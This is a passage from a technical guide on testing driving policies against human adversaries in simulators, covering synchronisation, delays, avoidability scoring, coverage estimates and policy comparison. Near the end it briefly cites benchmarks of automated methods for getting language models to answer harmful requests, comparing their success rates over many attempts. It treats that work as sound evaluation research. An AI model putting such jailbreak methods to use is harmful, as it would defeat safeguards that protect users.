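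Mixed tracks can produce an even more misleading result when the opponent is virtual, because the tested car's cameras don't show it. A policy that relies only on those cameras will drive straight through the opponent unless the platform adds it to the images.

### Keeping two clocks together

The simulator has to respond to the participant quickly, but a planner or a large network may need much longer to compute its next move. CommonRoad-Game handles this with two time steps. The simulator moves the cars every 10 ms, while the planner works in steps of 100 ms. The number of simulator steps between requests for a new plan is the ratio of the two, rounded to a whole number and never less than 1:

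N = max(1, round(100 / 10)) = 10

Each 10 ms step then goes as follows:

1. If the planner has finished a new plan, the simulator adopts it and finds the point on it closest to the automated car's current position.
2. The simulator reads the keyboard or wheel and moves the human-controlled car.
3. On every tenth step, the simulator sends the planner the state of both cars. If the planner is still busy with the previous request, the simulator skips this one.
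4. The automated car moves along the latest available plan.
5. The simulator waits until the real clock reaches the scheduled start of the next step.

If a step overruns, the simulator starts the next one without waiting and may skip drawing some images to catch up. If it falls too far behind, it resets the schedule to the current time.

If the policy receives a request every 100 ms and takes 80 ms to process it, the automated car can take up to 180 ms to start responding when a participant brakes just after a request. A policy that needed 120 ms would miss every second request and update only five times a second.

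Bi and Wang compared their method with a version that lacked this synchronisation:

| Measure | Synchronised | Not synchronised |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per 10 ms step | 4.1 ms | 22.8 ms |
| Largest accumulated error | 90.7 ms | 1,998 ms |
| Error at the end of the run | 1.5 ms | 402 ms |
| Steps that took longer than 10 ms to compute | 37.7% | 56.4% |

The improvement is large, but the test was easy. It used one automated car with a simple rule-based planner, and the reported ratios imply that the run lasted only about 15 seconds. Over a third of the steps still overran, and a large neural network on the same computer could make this much worse. The largest accumulated error is about 200 ms in the paper's text, roughly twice the figure in its table.

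The temporary errors matter even though the final error is tiny. In the published algorithm, the human-controlled car moves according to the time that has actually passed, while the automated car always advances by the planned 10 ms. If the simulator falls 90 ms behind, an automated car travelling at 15 m/s is almost 1.4 m short of where it should be. According to a caption elsewhere in the paper, however, both cars use the measured time, so a tester should check the code. The automated car also takes its position from the last whole entry in its plan instead of interpolating between entries. As described, it would stay in place for up to ten steps and then jump 1.5 m.

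### When the adapter causes the failure

An adapter connects the simulator to the planner. This software converts the participant's car into an obstacle in the planner's format and predicts the car's path by assuming that she keeps her current speed and steering angle.

Suppose she is travelling at 15 m/s and has just begun to brake at 6 m/s². The adapter predicts that she will cover 30 m in the next two seconds, but she covers only 18 m, so the planner's input includes 12 m of free road that won't exist. Each new request corrects her speed, but the new prediction again assumes that she will stop braking at once. If the automated car hits her, the planner may have made a sensible decision based on a bad prediction.

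In Bi and Wang's demonstration, a person driving with a keyboard deliberately cut in, stopped and blocked the automated car's path. The rule-based planner braked and stopped behind her. The other planner, which generates many possible paths and picks one, used the adapter's prediction and changed lanes. Neither planner was a learned policy, so the demonstration shows that the simulator can run such encounters, but it doesn't show how a learned policy would handle them.

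A learned policy may predict the participant's path itself from recent positions, without needing the adapter's prediction. In that case, the tester should supply those positions at the same intervals as in training. If the policy does expect a predicted path, the tester can replay the encounter with the participant's actual path in place of the prediction. If a collision no longer happens in the replay, the adapter probably caused it.

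### What a delay does to the gap

At a closing speed of 15 m/s, a delay of 100 ms makes the real gap 1.5 m smaller than the one on the screen. An error like this can change whether a trial counts as a failure. In the earlier merge example, the participant's second successful feint ended with a gap of 4.55 m, under the 5 m limit, while she was closing at 6.7 m/s. If the tester had measured the gap 80 ms too early, it would have been just over 5 m, and the policy would have passed.

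The closing speed gives the correct position error only if both cars' positions are equally old. In a linked simulator, one car's position may arrive late while the other's is current, and the error then depends on the late car's own speed. Two cars side by side at 22 m/s (about 80 km/h) have a closing speed of zero, but if one position arrives 100 ms late, that car appears 2.2 m too far back.

Goedicke and colleagues measured their delays with an ordinary action camera, filming both participants and their screens at 30 frames a second. Head movements appeared on the screen within the same frame, and so did events shared between the two computers. Each delay was therefore at most 33 ms, in which a car at 15 m/s travels half a metre. That is below the 50 ms they cite as acceptable in racing games. The measurement doesn't include the time between pressing a pedal and seeing the car respond,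 or the time a policy would need to compute. A tester could also film the pedal, and filming at 240 frames a second would narrow the uncertainty to about 4 ms.

Accurate clocks make it possible to tell how old a message is, but they don't make it arrive faster. On the Tongji track, ordinary network synchronisation keeps clocks within 10 ms of each other, and a more precise method keeps them within 50 nanoseconds. Messages from the roadside equipment can still take up to 200 ms to arrive, and a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m in that time.

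With an accurate time stamp, the receiver can correct most of this error by assuming that the car has kept its speed. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s² during those 200 ms, the corrected position is only 12 cm off, but the speed is still wrong by 1.2 m/s. The policy in the merge example multiplied the speed difference by three seconds, so its predicted gap would be wrong by 3.6 m.

The policy's own computing time is harder to deal with. A simulator without a participant can pause while the policy computes, but a person can't drive in a simulation that keeps freezing. One solution is to carry out every decision a fixed time after the observation it is based on, for example 150 ms, so that the policy behaves the same on fast and slow computers. This delay has to be longer than the slowest computation and should ideally match the delay in the real vehicle.

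### Starting every encounter in the same way

Small differences at the start can change who goes first. In the experiment by Siebinga and colleagues, both cars came out of a tunnel in which participants could watch them but not control them. Participants gained control only when both cars were outside. The researchers chose the starting positions by projected headway, the distance between the two front bumpers at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. If car A is d_A metres from the merge point and car B is d_B metres away, with speeds v_A and v_B, and A arrives first, this distance is

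h = d_B − v_B × (d_A / v_A)

For example, suppose car A is 50 m away at 10 m/s and car B is 54 m away at 10.4 m/s. A arrives after five seconds, when B is 2 m behind, so the projected headway is 2 m. The cars were 4.5 m long, so any projected headway below that meant a collision unless one of the drivers reacted.

The researchers used 11 combinations of headway and speed difference. In five of the ten unequal combinations, the same driver went first in every trial that didn't end in a collision. According to their statistical model, each extra metre of projected headway roughly tripled a driver's odds of going first. A half-metre shift, which a short network delay could easily cause, would change the odds by a factor of almost 1.8.

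The Delft experiment with headsets used cruise control up to a marked point, although participants could already steer. The planner ran on a separate computer, and Scarì and colleagues warn that imperfect synchronisation between the simulators may have shifted the cars slightly at handover. Errors can be much larger without automatic control of the approach. Some StrangeLand participants didn't start driving when told to, so the two cars never met.

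The tester can vary the predefined starting conditions between trials. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, the participant's car always started at 15 m/s, while the automated car's starting speed varied randomly around that speed with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. This variation makes it harder for participants to memorise one winning move. The tester should record the actual speeds and use the same set of starts for every policy.

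If the learned policy has a memory, the tester must also decide whether it receives observations while cruise control drives or starts with an empty memory at the handover. The first option is closer to normal driving, but the policy's memory then contains several seconds of driving that it did not control. In both cases, the tester should set limits before the study, such as 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s, and repeat any trial that exceeds them at handover, regardless of whether the policy later failed.

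### What to freeze and what to record

Besides freezing the policy's weights, the tester should keep the same simulator and adapter versions, map, vehicle motion model, computer, and any safety rules that can override the policy. The tester should also fix or record the random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. This makes it possible to reproduce the policy's random choices when replaying a participant's recorded actions, although a live participant may still act differently each time.

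Default settings can easily change a test without the tester noticing. If the user doesn't specify a map, PufferDrive's local program picks one at random. Its default weights file also differs from the one the documentation names for the interactive demonstration. In the default mode, a car that reaches its goal returns to its starting point and the simulator removes all the other vehicles, so vehicles can no longer collide with each other. A tester would probably want the mode in which the car stops instead.

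During each encounter, the tester should record the following, all with time stamps from the same clock:

- the participant's raw pedal, wheel or key inputs, before any smoothing
- the true position, direction, speed and acceleration of both road users
- the policy's observations, exactly as it received them
- the policy's outputs, and the commands that the car actually carried out
- the time at which each observation, decision and command occurred
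- skipped planning requests, missed frames and clock resets
- a video of what the participant saw, and her head direction if the headset tracks it

An investigation needs a stored record of the policy's observations, because the true positions don't show whether the participant's car was out of range, missing from an image or observed 100 ms late. The observations are the easiest item to leave out, since the true positions seem to contain the same information. PufferDrive lets the user hold down a key to see what a trained agent receives, which is useful for a quick check but not enough for an investigation.

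Mukoya and colleagues recorded positions 20 times a second, which is ample for a pedestrian. But a car at 15 m/s moves 75 cm between records at that rate, so a tester who wants to measure near misses should record more often.

### A pilot checklist

The tester should run the first five checks below before inviting participants, and the last three whenever a pilot session produces a failure. Each check changes one part of the equipment and keeps the policy the same, except the sixth, which changes only the policy.

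| Check | Result if the equipment works | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Run the policy in its usual traffic, without a participant | Collision rate close to the one from its original simulator | Wrong units, axes, input order or weights file |
| Drive both cars side by side at the same constant speed for a minute | The gap stays the same | Clocks drifting apart, or one car's position arriving late |
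| Play the same recorded inputs twice with the same seed | The two runs match to within a few centimetres | Unrecorded randomness or variable computing time |
| Film the pedal, the screen and a clock together | A short, steady delay | Slow graphics, network or input device |
| Start 20 encounters and compare the cars at handover | All within the limits set in advance | Faulty cruise control or a late handover |
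| Replace the policy with a simple rule-based driver and replay the participant's actions | It reacts promptly to her car | Her car reaches the driving software late or not at all |
| Replay the failure, pausing the simulator while the policy computes | The failure remains | Too little computing power, or too short an allowance for it |
| Replay the failure with exact positions or her actual path, if the policy accepts them | The failure remains | Faulty detection if positions fix it, or a faulty adapter if her path does |

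## Scoring an encounter that two parties produced

Either the participant or the tested car could usually have prevented a collision between them, so a count of collisions doesn't measure the policy alone. Measures of delay and yielding have the same problem. If the tested car waits four seconds at a junction, the policy may be too cautious, the participant may have blocked the way, or each may have been waiting for the other.

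### Where the usual measures mislead

| Measure | Definition | How a participant can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The two road users touch | She rams a car that had no way out |
| Time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed | She stays slow, then accelerates late |
| Post-encroachment time | Time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it | She crosses right behind the tested car, at no risk, and creates an apparent near miss |
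| Who went first | Order through the merge or crossing point | She lets the tested car go in order to trap it |
| Hard braking | Deceleration above a stated limit, such as 4 m/s² | She cuts in, so that even a good driver has to brake hard |

Time to collision assumes that both cars keep their present speed, and a feint exploits that assumption. In the successful feint of the earlier merge example, the participant gained 9 m/s over the three seconds of the lane change. When the tested car pulled out, she was the slower of the two, so time to collision was undefined. After one second it was 11.5 seconds, after two it was 2.25, and at the end of the lane change it was 0.5. A tester who checked only the moment of pulling out would have recorded a safe decision. The lowest value in the encounter reveals the danger but doesn't show who created it.

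Which car went first can also be a poor guide to how the policy behaved. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Cornell intersection experiment, the never-yield car went first in 185 of 195 trials and the responsive car in 84 of 200. The "always-yield" car still went first in 48 of 199, because some participants waited for it. A tester who saw only those 48 results might think the car was assertive.

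Hard braking is easier to interpret when compared with the braking the situation required. A car closing at u m/s on another car g metres ahead must decelerate at u²/(2g) or more to avoid hitting it, if the other car keeps its speed. With a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 15 m, that is 2.1 m/s², so braking at 7 m/s² is excessive. With a gap of 5 m, it is 6.4 m/s², so braking at 7 m/s² is about right. The tester should use the gap and closing speed at the moment the cut-in began, because a policy that reacts late increases the braking it needs.

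### Would a careful driver have avoided it?

In avoidability scoring, the tester replays the participant's recorded movements, replaces the policy with a model of a careful reference driver from a chosen moment onward, and checks whether the cars still collide.

One such driver appears in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the rules that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe publishes for approving automated lane keeping systems. The United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which entered into force in January 2021. An annex offers two models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance. In a cut-in, the first model works as follows:

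1. The driver notices the cut-in when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The model treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the time to collision is under two seconds. At a closing speed of 8 m/s, it is under two seconds for any gap below 16 m. Ignoring the build-up, the distance needed is

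8 × 1.15 + 8² / (2 × 7.6) = 9.2 + 4.2 = 13.4 m

The collision is avoidable if the participant is 15 m ahead when the driver notices her, but unavoidable at 12 m, where the reference driver hits her at about 4.6 m/s.

Including the build-up changes the first verdict, because the driver then needs 15.7 m and hits, at a little over 3 m/s, the car that was 15 m ahead. The regulation's second model reacts in 0.75 seconds but brakes at no more than 6 m/s², so its limit is different.

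| Reference driver | Distance needed | 15 m gap | 12 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, ignoring build-up | 13.4 m | Avoidable | Unavoidable |
| First model, with build-up | 15.7 m | Unavoidable | Unavoidable |
| Reaction time and strongest braking of the second model, with build-up | 13.2 m | Avoidable | Unavoidable |

The result also depends on when the tester measures the gap. Suppose the participant's car is 1.8 m wide, starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane and moves sideways at 1 m/s. It touches the lane marking 0.475 seconds after the reference driver notices it, and the gap shrinks by 3.8 m in that time. If the gap is 12 m when the car touches the marking, it was 15.8 m when the driver noticed, which is just enough even with the build-up. If she swerves at 2 m/s and the gap at the marking is still 12 m, it was only 13.9 m when the driver noticed, and the collision is unavoidable.

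The regulation's models cover a car that stays in its lane while another cuts in, leaves the lane or brakes. They don't apply to the merge example, because there the tested car itself pulled out, and the fault lay in accepting the gap. UNECE also expects automated systems to prevent some collisions that a human could not, so calling a collision "unavoidable" doesn't mean that the policy did as well as it could have.

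As in any replay, the participant's recorded car doesn't respond to the new driver, so the result applies only to the path she drove.

Simpler rules can be too generous to the participant. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses a language model to write scenarios that make a car crash in CARLA. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had either 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m, where v is the car's speed in m/s. The rule includes no reaction time. If "clear distance" means free road in the car's own lane, a collision can count as avoidable even after an extreme cut-in. For example, if a participant cuts in 12 m ahead of a car that never brakes and is hit 1.5 seconds later, the collision counts as avoidable because the lane was still empty for the first half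 second of the two-second window.

Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds themselves and that the result is only weak evidence of a correctable fault. In their experiments with CARLA's built-in driver, 40% of collisions were avoidable under one speed setting for the tested car and 80% under the other.

Reference models of careful driving disagree about which collisions are avoidable. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an adversarial algorithm to cause collisions that a careful driver would have avoided, then checked the results against three references. On city streets, the regulation's second model would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions, a Japanese careful-driver model 79.7%, and a set of formal safe-distance rules 97.1%. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions,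 and none would have avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the collision counts as avoidable depends on which reference the tester picks.

At roundabouts, the share that the second model would have avoided fell to 57.5%. Xiao and colleagues point out that a reference driver who can only brake has fewer ways to deal with cars coming from the side. Part of the drop may therefore come from the reference driver, so the lower figure alone doesn't show that the adversary had become less fair.

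### The driver who saw it coming

All these calculations start when the participant begins to cut in. A critic could object that a good driver would have noticed the participant lingering beside the lane and dropped back before then, so the 13.4 m would not have mattered.

Good evidence supports this objection. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 real cut-ins from the United States in which the driver behind narrowly avoided a crash. In 63% of cases, that driver began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The researchers then put the regulation's two models in the driver's place.

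The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases in which it reacted, typically by half a second, and it crashed in three. In all three, the other car moved sideways quickly, but the model waited until the car had moved 0.375 m and then for its fixed reaction time. A tester who uses this model will therefore excuse some collisions that ordinary drivers avoid. The sample contained only drivers who had avoided a crash, but this probably matters little, because crashes made up under 0.5% of the events it was drawn from.

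The second model can react before the other car enters its path. It compares the time the other car would take to reach that path sideways with the time the two cars would take to pass each other. For two 4.5 m cars with a 15 m gap and a closing speed of 8 m/s, it reacts if the other car would reach its path within (15 + 4.5 + 4.5)/8 + 0.1 = 3.1 seconds. If the cars are 1.7 m apart sideways, a drift of 0.55 m/s is enough to trigger a reaction.

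This model avoided every crash, but it braked more than two seconds before the human in five cases, and once for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues describe how such caution could make a test unfair. In their example, another car drifts slightly, stays in its lane for a second or two, then cuts in. The model avoids it only because it had already slowed down for a drift that a careful person might reasonably have ignored. A participant could easily stage this sequence. She could also make the model brake just by wobbling in her lane, which would make it easy to exploit.

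The scoring should limit how much anticipation it requires of the policy, because a driver could avoid any collision by crawling along far enough behind everyone else. A reasonable limit is what the policy could have anticipated from what was visible in the current encounter. A person will keep well back from a yellow car that has already cut in front of them three times, but a policy that starts each encounter afresh cannot use that history. This is hardly a fault on a road where the policy will probably never meet that driver again.

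The result also depends on when the reference driver takes over. If it takes over at the cut-in, it inherits any speeding by the policy, which may make the collision look unavoidable. If it takes over at the start of the encounter, the two cars may never come into conflict. A tester can run both models from the cut-in and sort collisions into those that late braking would have prevented, those that only anticipation would have prevented, and those that neither would have prevented. Collisions in the second group are worth replaying from the start of the encounter and reviewing on video.

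### Measuring how much each party contributed

Avoidability scoring takes the participant's actions as given. Another approach is to judge her conduct. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021) did this for adversarial algorithms in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*. An attacking car gained 10 points when the tested car crashed, but lost 10.5 for accelerating or braking too hard or for changing lanes, so the penalty for a single lane change exceeded the reward for a crash. This rule would be easy to apply to a participant's recorded inputs, but it would penalize her even for a courteous lane change 50 m ahead of the tested car.

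George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, propose a graded measure. It compares the number of collision-free options a road user had with the number it would have had if the other had behaved as expected. If V is the size of the tested car's set of safe accelerations, in any strength or direction, the participant's causal responsibility is

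(V if she behaves as expected − V given what she did) / V if she behaves as expected

Suppose the tested car has 80 safe options if she keeps her speed and lane, but only 20 after she cuts in. Her score is (80 − 20)/80 = 0.75. A score of 1 means that she left the car no safe options, and a negative score means that she gave it more than it would have had if she had kept her speed and lane. The tested car gets its own score for how it changed her options, and the two scores need not add up to 1.

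The result depends on what behaviour the tester expects. In the simplest version, the driver is expected to keep the same speed and direction, so failing to slow down for a queue counts against her only if another rule requires her to slow down. The calculation also covers only one short period of constant acceleration, so a policy that failed to use its safe options earlier can look blameless at the end.

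### Response maps

A response map describes the behaviour behind an outcome. It gives one road user's action for each situation, as a function of where both have recently been. An encounter has two such maps, one for the participant (h) and one for the tested car (c):

uₕ = Rₕ(xₕ, x꜀) and u꜀ = R꜀(x꜀, xₕ)

Here u is acceleration and x is a short history of positions.

An invented example shows why both maps matter. Suppose the tested car slows by 0.8 m/s for every 1 m/s that the participant slows, and she responds to it in the same proportion. If she first slows by 1 m/s, each round of responses is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 times the size of the last, and her total slowing levels off at 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 m/s. If the tested car instead slows by 1.3 m/s for every 1 m/s, the product is 1.04, so each round is slightly larger than the last and both cars eventually stop. This stand-off depends on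 how both parties respond, since the same policy would have got through without trouble if she had responded a little less strongly.

Broaddus and colleagues modelled only the participants' behaviour, using the Cornell data. Their model predicts a driver's use of the pedals from both cars' positions over a three-second window, which ends half a second earlier to allow for reaction time. The prediction is a weighted sum of those positions plus a constant, with the weights chosen to minimise the squared error. They fitted a separate model for each combination of layout, type of automated car and who went first. Of the 42 combinations, 31 had enough trials.

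Nineteen of the 31 maps showed the expected pattern, in which the driver braked as the automated car approached, waited, and accelerated once the way was clear. The maps also differed by type of automated car. In one layout, when the automated car went first, drivers braked if the responsive or "always-yield" car was close, but accelerated with the never-yield car, presumably because it would soon be out of the way.

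The evidence that the maps fit well is weaker than it looks. All 31 had a mean squared error below 1, which Broaddus and colleagues compare with a maximum of 4. But pedal use runs from −1 to 1, so a model that always predicted zero would also have an error of at most 1. The two largest errors, 0.63 and 0.59, come from combinations that the paper elsewhere lists as excluded for having too few trials. Broaddus and colleagues compare types of car using coloured plots of a few layouts, without a statistical test.

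When the trials are split by who went first, some of the difference between the maps may also be a difference between people. The "never-yield" car nearly always went first, so the trials where it did include almost every driver. The "always-yield" car went first in only a quarter of its trials, probably those with more hesitant drivers.

In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, a related study of human pairs, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) warn that a linear model may get the direction of a response right but its size wrong. For instance, drivers probably react less to a car the further away it is, and a fixed weight can't capture this. Such an error in size would make it hard to tell a product of 0.64 from one of 1.04.

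The tested policy's response to the participant is much easier to measure than the participant's response to the policy, because the policy's weights are frozen. A tester can feed the policy a recorded encounter, shift the participant's recent path back by a metre, and measure how the output changes. This requires no volunteers or model fitting, and it would show directly how strongly the policy reacts when the participant slows down.

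### How much behaviour the session covered

Each participant leads the tested car into different situations, so the tester also needs to know how much a session has left out. The simplest method is to divide the possible situations into a grid before testing and calculate the share of cells the session visited.

That share depends on the size of the cells. In the merge example, the scripts and the participant together produced 11 lane changes in 11 of the 25 cells, or 44%. If the tester divides every cell into four, the same lane changes cover 11 of 100 cells, or 11%. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without the grid. The tester should also mark any cells that the two cars cannot reach.

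Ghazal and colleagues divide the area around the tested car into nine positions, including the car's own, and sort the other cars' speeds into bins of 10 mph. Two cars with two steps each, as in their example, give (8 × 7)⁴, or about 9.8 million, combinations. To measure the difference between two scenarios, they divide the number of position-and-speed entries the scenarios share by the number of distinct entries across both, then subtract the result from one. If two scenarios match except that one car ends at 31 mph instead of 29, they share three of five entries and their difference is 0.4.

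The framework produced an average of 404 distinct clusters of failures per run, and 90% of failures counted as unique. The description of each scenario is so fine that these figures may reflect the grid as much as any variety in what went wrong. The description also includes what the other cars did, so two scenarios can look quite different and still expose the same fault in the tested car.

Counting types of failure gets closer to what developers need. It is useful to treat two failures as the same type if one repair would probably fix both. For example, the merge participant's feints at closing speeds of 9 m/s and 6.7 m/s would be one type. Two coders should first agree on written descriptions of the types using a few pilot recordings, then sort the remaining recordings separately, without knowing who was driving. Each coder can add new types.

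Suppose two raters agree on 34 of 40 failures, or 85%. If chance alone would produce 25% agreement, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is (0.85 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.8. The raters should discuss the other six failures but keep both original lists.

A discovery curve plots the number of fault types found so far against the number of encounters. If the curve is still climbing steeply at the end, the session was too short. If it has flattened, few faults may be left, or the participants may have been tired.

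Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed, and their Chao1 estimate works for failures too. If S is the number of types seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Suppose the 40 failures fall into 12 types, of which six appeared once and three twice. The estimated total is 12 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 18 types, so at least six more probably remain. This is because when many types have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen once divided by the number of failures, here 6/40 or 15%.

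The number 18 is an estimated minimum, and it is sensitive to the coding. If a coder merges two of the types seen once into a single type seen twice, there are 11 types, four seen once and four seen twice, and the estimate drops to 11 + 16/8 = 13.

Chao1 also assumes that each failure is an independent draw from the same set of types, with fixed probabilities. Participants in an adversarial test break this assumption whenever they learn. If everyone who found one of the six rare types had repeated it once, no type would have appeared only once, and the estimate would be 12. The test would then look complete only because of the repeats. The bonus scheme suggested earlier, which pays for up to three repeats, would encourage such repeats. Participants who share an exploit have a similar effect, and may also stop looking for new ones.

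One remedy is to count each type only once per participant. Suppose ten people took part, and eight types were each found by only one person and two others by two people. The version of the formula for this kind of count gives 12 + (9/10) × 8²/(2 × 2), or about 26, which is well above 18 because repeats by the same person no longer make a type look common. This doesn't correct for exploits that participants share with each other, so the tester should treat people who have talked to each other as one participant, or leave the later ones out of the estimate.

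### What participants' ratings add

Recordings of positions and speeds can't show that a driver felt unsafe or couldn't tell what the other car was going to do. Scarì and colleagues argue that testers should measure the effect on the driver, how the driver perceives the car and how much effort the encounter takes, as well as how the car performs. Their safety buttons tied a feeling to a moment in the encounter, whereas a questionnaire at the end mixes 40 trials together.

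The wording of a question limits what we can learn from the answers. Participants rated how well they understood "the other participant's intentions" at 3.5 out of 5 on average, but that rating covered human and automated cars together, so we can't tell from it whether the automated ones were harder to understand. Only the 13 people who had noticed a difference between colours rated its size, so their average of 3.75 excludes everyone who saw none. Scarì and colleagues suggest telling only one of two groups about the automated cars, to see how far the question about colours prompted the answers.

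Ratings are also poor evidence of fault. Someone who has just crashed may blame the other car for her own mistake. An adversary's high rating can reflect a weakness in the tested car. By her fifth try, the participant in the merge example would have called the car highly predictable, which is good in ordinary traffic but here let her trap it.

Questions with a checkable answer avoid some of these problems. In one method that Scarì and colleagues describe, people predict a vehicle's next move, say how confident they are, and later rate how surprised they were. These questions would disrupt the drive, but a tester could ask them afterwards by pausing a replay of an encounter the participant hasn't seen. Participants who are unsure have found the car hard to read, but those who are confident and wrong are a greater concern because on a road they would have acted on their prediction.

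## Comparing policies when every person gives a different test

A tester who scores every encounter fairly can still rank two policies wrongly, because participants learn how to beat a policy as they encounter it. After ten encounters with policy A, one participant knows how A tends to behave, while another may have learned much less from ten encounters with policy B. If B then fails less often, it may be the better policy or may just have faced weaker opponents.

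In an invented example, two policies each fail 60% of the time when someone carries out a certain feint. Policy A drifts sideways before it changes lanes, which reveals its weakness, so participants work out the feint after five encounters. They need 15 encounters to work it out against policy B. In a session of 20 encounters, they therefore use the feint 15 times against A and five times against B. A fails nine times (45%) and B fails three times (15%), but if the session continued, both would fail in 60% of the later encounters.

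Let F(π, σ) be the failure rate of policy π against opponents who drive like σ. People who learned on A drive like σ_A, and people who learned on B drive like σ_B. The observed difference then has two parts:

F(A, σ_A) − F(B, σ_B) = [F(A, σ_A) − F(B, σ_A)] + [F(B, σ_A) − F(B, σ_B)]

The first bracket compares the two policies against the same opponents, and the second compares the two groups of opponents against the same policy. In the example, the first bracket is zero and the second accounts for all 30 percentage points. This is adaptive-opponent confounding. The opponents change along with the policy, so comparing failure rates alone can't separate their effects.

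The second part is still somewhat informative, because a weakness that takes longer to find will probably cause less trouble on the road, at least until somebody publishes how to exploit it. But some of that part may be luck, if B's participants happened to learn more slowly or gave up sooner.

### Who meets which policy

In a between-person design, the tester randomly assigns each participant to one policy. Nobody can use a trick learned from one policy on the other, but one group may contain better drivers. In a within-person design, every participant meets both policies, so a skilled driver is equally hard on both, but she can try on the second policy whatever she learned from the first.

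Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, used both designs in one experiment. Each of the 63 drivers saw only one of four lane layouts but drove with all four shares of automated trucks in the traffic. Stable differences between drivers made up 52% to 77% of the variance in the main outcomes. These differences make comparisons between groups less precise, but they largely cancel out when the same people drive in every condition. With this sample, the smallest layout effect that could be reliably detected was more than twice the smallest detectable effect of truck share. The researchers had calculated that the layout comparison needed 116 drivers.

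Researchers usually control for order effects by counterbalancing, so that half the participants meet A first and half meet B first. Chen and colleagues instead randomised the order for each driver, and each truck share appeared in each position in the session between 8 and 22 times, compared with about 15 for an even spread. With small samples, it is safer to fix the balance in advance and randomise only who gets which order.

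Counterbalancing works well for fatigue and for practice with the pedals, which affect both policies about equally. It works badly for exploits, because a trick learned on A may work on B when the reverse isn't true. In these invented results, it does:

| Order | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20% | 30% |
| B first, then A | 25% | 10% |
| Average | 22.5% | 20% |

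A fails twice as often as B against newcomers. The averages are almost equal because people who had practised on A then made B fail much more often than newcomers did. A tester should therefore always report the first half of the session separately. It contains only half of the data, but it compares the policies across different people with no carry-over from earlier practice.

She could also mix the two policies at random within the session and give both cars the same colour, so that participants don't know which one they are facing. Participants then bring the same general experience to both policies. But they will probably look for tricks that work on both, and may miss one that works only on B. To test how each policy holds up against someone who has studied it, each person needs a long, uninterrupted run with one policy.

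### Encounters until the first failure

The failure rate over a whole session depends both on how long a participant takes to find a weakness and on how often she exploits it afterwards. Counting the encounters up to and including the first failure measures only how long she takes to find a weakness. If she causes her first failure in her seventh encounter, her score is seven, whatever she does later.

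If every encounter had the same chance of failure, p, the chance of no failure in k encounters would be (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average wait for a failure would be 1/p encounters. With p = 2.75%, the average wait is 36 encounters, and 57% of people would finish a session of 20 without seeing a failure. For these people, the tester knows only that the wait is longer than 20 encounters. If she leaves them out, the policy looks worse than it is, because the remaining results all come from people who saw a failure within 20 encounters.

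Another solution is to give people who never make the policy fail a score equal to the length of the session. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing automated methods for getting a language model to answer harmful requests. It counts the attempts until the first success and gives any request that never succeeds the maximum number allowed. The cap hides much of the difference between strong systems. With a cap of 20 encounters, a policy that fails in 2.75% of encounters has an average score of 15.5, and one that fails in 1% averages 18.2. Without the cap, the averages would be 36 and 100.

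It is better to plot the share of participants who haven't yet seen a failure after one encounter, two encounters and so on. The curve uses every participant's data, needs no cap, and shows whether the ranking depends on the length of the session. He and colleagues found that the ranking of two methods for attacking one language model depended on the number of attempts. Within five attempts, a method that refined its attacks step by step succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while a method that tried random variations succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 attempts, the random method led by 96% to 91.5%.

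The first failure a participant causes can be a fluke, so the tester should count only failures the policy could have avoided and check whether the participant can repeat them. The first success is still worth measuring. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding the first successful attack as well as the average cost per attack, because the average counts minor variants of one attack as separate finds and a real attacker may need only one that works.

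### A model with a term for each source of difference

A mixed-effects model can estimate the effects of policy, practice and individual drivers together. It is "mixed" because it combines effects that are the same for everyone with an effect that varies from person to person. Let p be the chance that participant i's encounter ends in a failure:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·P + β₂·k + β₃·P·k + uᵢ

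P is 0 for policy A and 1 for policy B, and k is the number of earlier encounters she has had with that policy. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1. The values in the table are invented.

| Term | Value | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| β₀, starting level | −3.5 | In a first encounter with A, an average participant has a 2.9% chance of causing a failure |
| β₁, policy | −0.7 | In a first encounter, the odds of failure with B are half those with A |
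| β₂, encounter number | 0.10 | With A, each further encounter raises the odds by about 11% |
| β₃, interaction | 0.05 | With B, each further encounter raises the odds by about 16%, so people learn to beat B faster |
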